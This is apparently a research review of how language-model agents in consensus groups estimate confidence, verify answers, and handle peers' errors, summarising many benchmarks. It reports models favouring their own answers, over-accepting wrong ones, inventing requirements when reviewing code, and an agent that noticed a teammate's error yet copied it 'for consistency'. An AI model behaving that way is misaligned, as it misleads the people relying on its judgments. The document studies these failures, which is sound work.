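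What a confidence score must provide depends on how the group uses it. An agent deciding which of its own answers to recheck only needs scores that rank those answers well. If the group compares scores from different agents, the scores must also be on the same scale. Otherwise, an agent that always states 95% will overrule a more accurate one that states 80%.

Calibration is also hard to compare between models because ECE depends on accuracy. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions and always states the same confidence *q*, its ECE is the gap between *a* and *q*. Two models that always state 100% confidence would therefore have ECEs of 0.1 and 0.4 if their accuracies were 90% and 60%. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reweighted models' answers so that each pair of models had equal accuracy. In some settings, this changed which model looked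 better calibrated in 53% of comparisons between a small and a large model.

### Asking for a number

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model can give calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

The best models have since become quite good at this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367,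 so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

These scores reflect more than high accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly, so the best it could have scored by stating the same confidence every time is 0.143. It did better than that, so its confidence must have separated some right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can earn a good score by recognising that kind of question, which is easier than noticing an error in a particular answer.

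Smaller or older models give much less useful confidence scores. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 on 2,000 questions about tables, barely better than guessing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B, which gave its top confidence 97.7% of the time, too often for a protocol to make much use of the score.

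### Reading the model's probabilities

P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, measures a model's confidence in an answer without asking it to state a number. The prompt gives the model a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. Before replying, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score is the probability of "true". Many commercial providers don't share these probabilities, so the method mostly suits models that researchers run themselves.

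Training a model to follow instructions and chat tends to make this signal less reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training. The expected calibration error (ECE) of P(True) rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B. Agents in a consensus group are almost always models that have had this training.

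A simpler approach scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is about 0.71. This needs no extra computation when the model has just written the answer, but the score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and scored each answer after different prompts. The score's AUROC averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for the models' stated confidence.

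A peer's answer comes from a different model and usually a different prompt, so the receiver's token probabilities partly measure whether the receiver would have phrased the answer the same way. Kim and Kang found that, under a given prompt, a model scored the answer it had written under that prompt higher than one it had written under another. An agent that sets a threshold using its own answers will therefore tend to judge its peers' answers too harshly.

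### Asking again

If a model gives the same answer every time, it may be more likely to be right. On the questions about tables, checking agreement among five samples gave an AUROC of 0.752, far above stated confidence (0.522) and P(True) (0.568). It needed five calls, while stated confidence needed one and P(True) needed two.

A model's agreement with itself across repeated samples can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate overall. When it reasoned step by step, its answer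 was wrong in 28% of high-agreement cases.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, but three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, showed the same overconfidence in a smaller check. Ding directly compared repeated sampling, stated confidence and P(True) on only 50 questions and found that none was clearly better than the others. The large advantage of sampling on table questions may not hold elsewhere.

Sampling applies less directly to a peer's answer than to an agent's own. A receiver can solve the problem ten times and count how often its answer matches the peer's, but this doesn't examine the peer's reasoning and would miss a mistake that both agents make.

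### Checking a given solution

A verification prompt shows the model a problem and a solution, and asks whether the solution is correct. The wording can be the same for the agent's own answer and a peer's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used such a prompt on 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and asked for reasoning before a final "correct" or "incorrect". They measure the value of verification by "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers that the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the invented example from the first section, 900 of 1,000 answers were right, and the agent accepted 730, of which 720 were right. The gain is 98.6% − 90% = 8.6 percentage points.

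A verdict from such a prompt often leans towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If half of a group's answers were right, about 71% of those this verifier accepted would be right. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical answers, leaned the other way in another test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

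Asking a model which of two answers is better requires no threshold. It suits an agent that has to choose between its own answer of 42 and a peer's answer of 48. However, the prompt yields a winner even when both answers are wrong, so a group can't use it to find out that it should start again.

Critique is the most demanding method, since the model must mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. The first wrong step is the error. If a six-step solution contains one mistake, a random guess at its location is right one time in six, whereas a random guess at "correct" or "incorrect" is right half the time. The bias towards acceptance also appears in critique. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-level checking on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked the overwhelming majority of steps as correct, whichever model had written them. When a model does this, a high score for recognising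 correct steps is weak evidence that it can detect errors.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Hidden-state probes usually distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than the model's stated judgements do. On Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the best probe reached 0.837. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal in five models on seven sets of questions. A simple linear classifier on averaged activations had a mean AUROC of 0.83. It got most of the benefit from only 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more complicated classifiers added little.

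Probes transfer poorly to tasks they weren't trained on. When Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3 8B on one kind of task and tested them on another, the best signal averaged about 0.75, and raw activations lost most of their advantage. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes trained on trivia were close to chance on GSM8K's math problems. A group of agents that moves between subjects would need labelled answers for each one.

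It is also unclear what the probes detect. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A signal present before the answer can reflect the difficulty of the question or the model's grasp of it, but not a mistake made partway through the answer. Such a signal might help to decide which agent to trust on a question, but it can't help a receiver choose between one peer's answer of 42 and another's answer of 48, because both answer the same question.

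In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the probes usually did about as well with the other model's activations. But the two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could do well by predicting whether the other model itself would be right. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

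A receiver can't read a peer's activations but may be able to use its own to judge the peer's answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model read a question with a supplied answer, then compared its activations with the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in 50 labelled examples. This gave an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for token probabilities. The advantage may be less general than it looks, since the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. An AUROC of 0.693 is also well below what probes achieve on a model's own answers in familiar tasks.

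### Wording, order and authorship

Kim and Kang tested whether an agent's judgement of an answer depends on its correctness by supplying answers, without saying who wrote them, and asking for a stated confidence. Confidence was only 5.6 percentage points higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one from another model. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points. The form of the answer therefore affected confidence about twice as much as whether it was correct, at least for these small models.

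*Checking the Checkers* describes more extreme tests, in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock phrase used to open a chain of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The question's wording can also affect the judgement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes comparison problems in which the words "more", "less" or "equal" made models more likely to choose the answer that matched the word, even when the logic was the same.

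Order matters most in side-by-side comparisons. On 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. The survey adds that this bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which is when a group most needs a good judge. An agent can ask for each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep only the verdicts that don't change.

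Models also show position bias when they judge one answer at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models favour scores at particular positions in the list of options. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Randomly reordering the options a few times reduced the error for most models.

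Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of authorship by showing a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers tested every option, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from apparent authorship rather than any work the model had done.

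If the bias raised an agent's scores for all its own answers equally, it would spoil calibration but not change how those answers rank against each other. It does more damage when the agent compares its answer with a peer's. Suppose an agent would give its own wrong answer 60% and a peer's right answer 70% if it didn't know who wrote them. An extra 16 points would raise its own answer to 76% and put it ahead of the peer's.

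An explicit label has a similar effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models from 2025 and 2026 rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged about 4.9 when the label read "your own selection" and 4.5 when it read "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own work after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. Story elements have no right answer, so labels might matter less for arithmetic. Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on blog posts by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which the label "Claude" raised the scores that three commercial models gave and "Gemini" lowered them.

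## How well do models recognise wrong answers, their own and others'?

Early research mostly tested whether a model could improve its own answers. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models reviewing their reasoning without outside feedback often changed right answers to wrong ones and became less accurate overall. Either the models couldn't find their mistakes or they couldn't correct them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. Models struggled to find logical mistakes even in unambiguous cases, but they did better on all five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

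Later benchmarks focused on finding errors. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) built ReaLMistake from real errors made by models, and ProcessBench (2024) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when they were also shown the correct one.

### Proofs and hardware code

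Models have improved greatly since then, but their accuracy varies widely between tasks. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 888 proofs of university-level mathematics that other models had written. Experts judged whether each proof was valid and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The researchers had already removed proofs that a checking model could easily judge, so the rest were probably harder to assess than a typical peer's answer.

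*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on short modules of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of the 114 designs had a correct and a buggy version, and the model saw one at a time. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models, and simulation confirmed which versions were buggy.

The table shows some of the results, with wrong items counted as positives. The precision figures are calculated from the other two columns, assuming that half the items are wrong. This is exactly true for the hardware test and roughly true for the proofs.

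| Model | Task | Wrong items caught (recall) | Right items rejected (false alarms) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Proofs | 73.3% | 21.1% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Proofs | 70.6% | 21.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs | 49.0% | 6.0% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proofs | 37.9% | 3.6% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hardware | 96.5% | 1.8% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hardware | 99.1% | 5.3% | 95% |
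| GPT-5.4 | Hardware | 96.5% | 28.9% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hardware | 98.2% | 58.8% | 63% |

Most models accepted too many invalid proofs. When checking hardware code, they rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct code. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed half of the invalid proofs but fewer than 1% of the bugs, so a model that accepts many wrong answers on one task won't necessarily do so on another.

If only one proof in ten were invalid, and GPT-5.5 had the same recall and false alarm rate, about 28% of the proofs it rejected would actually be invalid.

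A model can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but its explanation adequately matched the experts' in only 55.1% of cases. Among the hardware reviewers, the best models almost always named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained only 41%. In a discussion, an agent like this would send its peers looking for a defect that doesn't exist.

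### Which errors do models miss?

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. These shares partly reflect how common each type of error was in the test. But structural faults caused only two of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when it wrote proofs itself, so a model may miss errors in others' work that it rarely makes in its own.

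Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two ways models miss errors in competition proofs. A model may repeat the flawed step and approve it, or it may supply the missing argument itself and then mark the proof correct. A model that is good at filling gaps may be especially prone to the second mistake.

Small changes to a correct proof are also hard to catch. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) planted several kinds of error in formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% when the error involved inserted Python code, but 52% when the wrong proof differed only slightly from a correct one. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 40% on the same two kinds of error.

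False alarms have different causes from missed errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance in demanding a step that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Models reviewing hardware designs misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

Some mistakes come from the wording of the prompt. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong proofs) by more than a quarter, because it led models to reject correct proofs. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the model's reasoning led to the opposite verdict. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical operation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first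 fixed all 15 cases and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

### Planted errors, bad labels and guessing

In tests on factual text, researchers often plant errors so that they know exactly what is wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a benchmark of financial documents in which a model generated the errors, GPT-4o checked whether they suited their context, and five experts removed or refined the unsuitable ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automated reviewers of scientific papers on contradictions that a language model had inserted. The baseline systems did fairly badly, even though human raters found that 34% of the contradictions didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them. Every system did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

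Mahmud's comparison is cleaner because it used the same 42 designs for both kinds of error. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), so planted bugs made them look better at catching errors. Planted bugs often changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones came from models trying to write correct code. The models rejected correct versions about equally often in both tests.

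Planted errors can be realistic. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years' experience couldn't reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. But that doesn't show that models detect both equally easily. In *DataTrace* (2026), the planted faults in data-processing systems were of different kinds from the natural faults collected, but the models ranked in the same order on both. Tests with planted errors may therefore be more useful for choosing between models than for estimating how many errors a model will miss.

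A benchmark can also mislabel correct work as wrong. Mahmud found six "buggy" modules that were functionally correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. They accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses across all 12 models. Removing them reduced the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

A judge can also score well by calling nearly every item wrong, if most of them are. Naik and colleagues developed prompts on a set of 200 proofs, 140 of which were wrong. A judge that rejected every proof would have been right 70% of the time, although its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), models had to decide which of an automatic checker's warnings about formal mathematics pointed to real defects. DeepSeek-V3 dismissed almost no warnings, so it had perfect recall, but its precision was 0.68. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 0.92 and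 a recall of 0.83. Their scores on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, were close, at 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.87 for GPT-5.2, even though DeepSeek-V3 had barely filtered the warnings.

### Must a judge be able to solve the problem?

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer can grade an answer only by solving the problem itself. Suppose the judge solves a four-option question with probability c, is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options when it fails, and accepts a peer's answer only if it matches its own. It will then reject a right answer with probability 1 − c and accept a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/3. If c is 0.7, it rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. It would accept more wrong answers if it tended to make the same mistakes as its peer.

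This could help explain why weaker reviewers of hardware code rejected so much correct code. It doesn't explain the results on proofs, where there was often no short answer to compare and most models accepted too much. *Competence, Not Accuracy* limits its model to questions with a single answer. A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to assess answers to it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, judges usually chose the better of two revisions even when they couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves.

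Being able to solve problems seems to help models reject wrong answers. Kong and colleagues compared 11 models on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between proof writing and overall judging performance was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers were too strict. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it judged in this subset.

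Weaker models can also serve as judges. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also searched for prompts that would help another open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Using 12 different prompts, the model found almost all of them, and with the strictest single prompt it found 108. But with these prompts it also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The model could find most of the errors when a prompt directed it to the right place, but it was less able to tell real errors from false alarms.

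How easily an error is caught also depends on the ability of the model that made it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models judge answers from 15 models and found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Weaker models more often left obvious signs, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* found the same pattern with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three spotted errors more easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Most of the bugs in Mahmud's test came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, which may be one reason that reviewers caught so many. In a mixed group, the strongest agent will probably make the fewest mistakes, but its peers will be less likely to notice them.

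### The same error in a model's own words

A model's own errors may be harder for it to catch because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it treats its own text differently. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The questions ranged from trivial ones to multi-step mathematics.

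Tsui measured how often the model reached the right answer despite the error, and defined the "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models, which train on long solutions that include false starts and corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

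The models often had the knowledge they needed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words that signal a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These results measure whether models recover from errors, rather than whether they detect them. A model that ignores the user's wrong answer and solves the problem again gets full credit, even if it did not detect the error. When a model stops after its own wrong answer, it may have learned to stop once an answer looks complete.

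The errors in the main experiment also weren't the models' own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as outside text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly overcome the blind spot, because one agent's output becomes another's input. But if the second agent is a copy of the first, then judging by these figures, it will probably still miss most of the first agent's errors.

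Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured detection more directly in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct, and the software's own tests showed which worked. When a patch appeared in a fresh context as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same response, mainly because models gave higher ratings to their own failing patches.

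Telling a model who had written the code had much less effect than changing where the code appeared in the conversation. In a related test on insecure code, statements such as "you wrote this" usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own earlier reply. The effect of position was also much weaker when the patch came from another model. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on another model's code could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own.

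It is less clear whether reasoning solves the problem. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias in its ratings of harmful code. Models may catch a mistake more easily while still working than when criticising a finished answer.

In many consensus protocols, an agent's own answer appears in its earlier turn, while its peers' answers arrive as new input. The agent may therefore be more likely to accept its own mistake than the same mistake from a peer.

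### Do models favour their own answers?

Models acting as judges often prefer their own answers to another model's. This preference may be justified, since a strong model's answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. The harmful kind, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, was most common on questions that the judge answered badly.

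That finding still doesn't establish favouritism, because a judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging other models' answers to it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, and how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question instead. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

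In a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0%. This was 6.5 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so the 30.0% was not evidence of self-preference. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave other models'. With this comparison as a control, about half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended questions it was 22.9 points.

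Most of these judges are now old, but newer models also show signs of favouritism. When Mahmud used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assess reviewers' explanations, both gave higher marks to models from their own developer, by up to 9 percentage points in Claude's case. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that judges favour models that are from their own family or behave like them. Using a different model as the judge may therefore not remove the bias if it is closely related to the model being judged.

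The evidence on reasoning is mixed here too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after adding their control.

### When reporting an error counts as making one

Error detection in a group is also hard to measure, because an agent that points out a peer's mistake usually has to mention it, and a judge may then count the mistake as the agent's own hallucination. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes how this distorted Rodrigues's research.

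In June 2026, Rodrigues reported that letting agents read all of their teammates' messages raised their hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658. He attributed the increase to contamination, the spread of one agent's false belief to the others, but has since withdrawn that claim. He had kept only summaries of the judge's decisions from the June runs, so he couldn't rescore them, but he did rescore the saved messages from a later version of the experiment.

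In that version, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor planned a trip together. The researcher gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport. A language model judge then compared each message with six facts and flagged any fact that the message contradicted. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but that the task said Barcelona, the judge could flag the mention of Lisbon, even though the planner had caught the error.

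For the new scoring, three models from different companies classified each wrong value as the agent's own assertion or one it attributed to another source. The table shows the average share of facts flagged per message for agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | No messages exchanged | All messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any contradiction | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, any wrong value mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
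| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted as true | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges also found a large increase when they counted every mention, but all of it came from agents reporting wrong values. Assertions fell slightly, which could be chance.

The scoring rule explains the size of the distortion. The judge scored eight messages in each run, five of them from the booking agent's two teammates. If all five correctly report that the booking agent has the wrong destination and airport, each mentions two wrong values out of six facts. This adds (5 × 2/6) ÷ 8 = 0.208 to the group's score, although nobody has been misled. In the actual runs, the teammates' reports of these two facts added 0.204. None of their 50 messages asserted the wrong destination; 49 attributed it to another source, and one gave the right destination.

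The correction is uncertain. No person has yet checked the new labels, and only ten runs had full message sharing. In a larger set of new runs, the rate of asserted errors fell by 0.051 if two judges had to agree but rose by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. With agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, teammates adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 messages. The prompts also included instructions to point out discrepancies, although reported errors still increased without those instructions.

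The two scoring methods can give opposite results with newer agents. In 16 runs per condition with Claude Opus 5.5, sharing messages reduced the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018, according to a judge based on the same model. The rate of all mentions rose by 0.228, so the original method would have scored this large improvement as a large increase in hallucination.

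## What does an agent do when a peer's wrong answer reaches it?

The tests so far mostly asked a model outright whether an answer was right. In a group, an agent has to notice a peer's mistake without being asked to check for one, and then act on it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fail to do this when they could have answered correctly without the peer.

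### One question, with and without the message

Gong and colleagues studied a simple handoff in which one agent drafts an answer with its reasoning, and a second agent, the receiver, reads the draft alongside its own evidence and gives the final answer. The evidence was as good as it could be, either a full description of the database or the passages that contain the answer. The researchers changed only the draft, keeping the question and evidence fixed. The receiver saw the original draft, a version with reasoning for the opposite conclusion, or a placeholder instead of a draft.

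The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD requires writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages in the main experiment. Its errors occurred naturally, at rates from 13% of questions on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD. The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus.

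A question counted as solvable if the receiver got it right in at least two of three runs without the message. Across the five receivers, 2,667 of the 3,750 receiver-question pairs were solvable. When the receivers saw the message, they got 297 of those wrong, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

These rates understate the effect of a wrong message, because they include questions on which the peer was right. After receiving a peer's message, GPT-4o-mini failed 12 of the 58 BIRD questions it could solve alone, or 21%. The peer was wrong on 17 of those 58 questions, and GPT-4o-mini failed 11 of the 17, or 65%. Receivers resisted wrong answers better on HotpotQA. When the peer was wrong on a question the receiver could solve alone, GPT-4o-mini gave up its right answer 27% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 16% and Kimi K2.6 4%.

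Gong and colleagues checked 82 cases, most of them from HotpotQA, in which an agent lost a correct answer after receiving a peer's message. In 77 of them (94%), the agent had given the peer's specific wrong answer. This suggests that the messages didn't just confuse the agents, since confusion should produce more varied errors.

The reversed messages also show this. The table gives average scores out of 100, based on overlap with the correct answer.

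| Benchmark and original message | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, peer right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, peer wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| LBMusique, peer right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| LBMusique, peer wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

In the first row, the evidence alone was enough for a score of 90.8. Changing a correct message to an incorrect one lowered the score to 57.0, even though the evidence was still available.

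Reversing a message also changed much of its reasoning, so the researchers tried a smaller edit. They replaced the final answer and at most one sentence but kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, which left a contradiction that a careful reader could have noticed. GPT-4o-mini still switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 LBMusique questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions that it could solve alone. Kimi K2.6 switched on 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On BIRD, three receivers switched only once in 113 cases, perhaps because the rest of the message still showed how to build the query.

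### Citing the evidence and following the peer

Gong and colleagues tested whether agents follow a wrong peer because they never looked at their own evidence. They asked agents that received a peer's answer to reason step by step, then examined 60 cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.6 gave up a right answer. Two annotators agreed that in nearly all of these cases, the model had cited relevant evidence before adopting the peer's answer.

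One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 cited both facts, wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang too, "for consistency". Another question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The evidence listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. Without a peer's message, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose 2010. After reading a peer's answer of 2005, it quoted only the league win.

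In the first failure, the receiving model noticed the conflict and deferred anyway, while in the second it may never have noticed it. The annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so it is unknown how often the receiving models had spotted the error.

A peer's answer can also change how an agent interprets the question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked alone on a question about the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*, it named Laurence Olivier, husband of the actress Vivien Leigh. When a peer had answered "Rhett Butler", it interpreted the question as being about the character Leigh played. Some correct answers may therefore be lost more because the question is ambiguous than because the agent fails to use evidence.

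Telling receivers to reason step by step did not reliably stop them from following a peer's wrong answer. On HotpotQA, the rate at which they followed natural errors changed by at most two percentage points for three of four models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%, though this wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 often ignored the instruction, and it gave no real reasoning in 87% of the cases where it lost a correct answer. On LBMusique, Kimi K2.6's rate fell from 91% to 45% with reasoning, but on only 11 questions. GPT-4o-mini followed the peer on all nine of its questions with or without reasoning.

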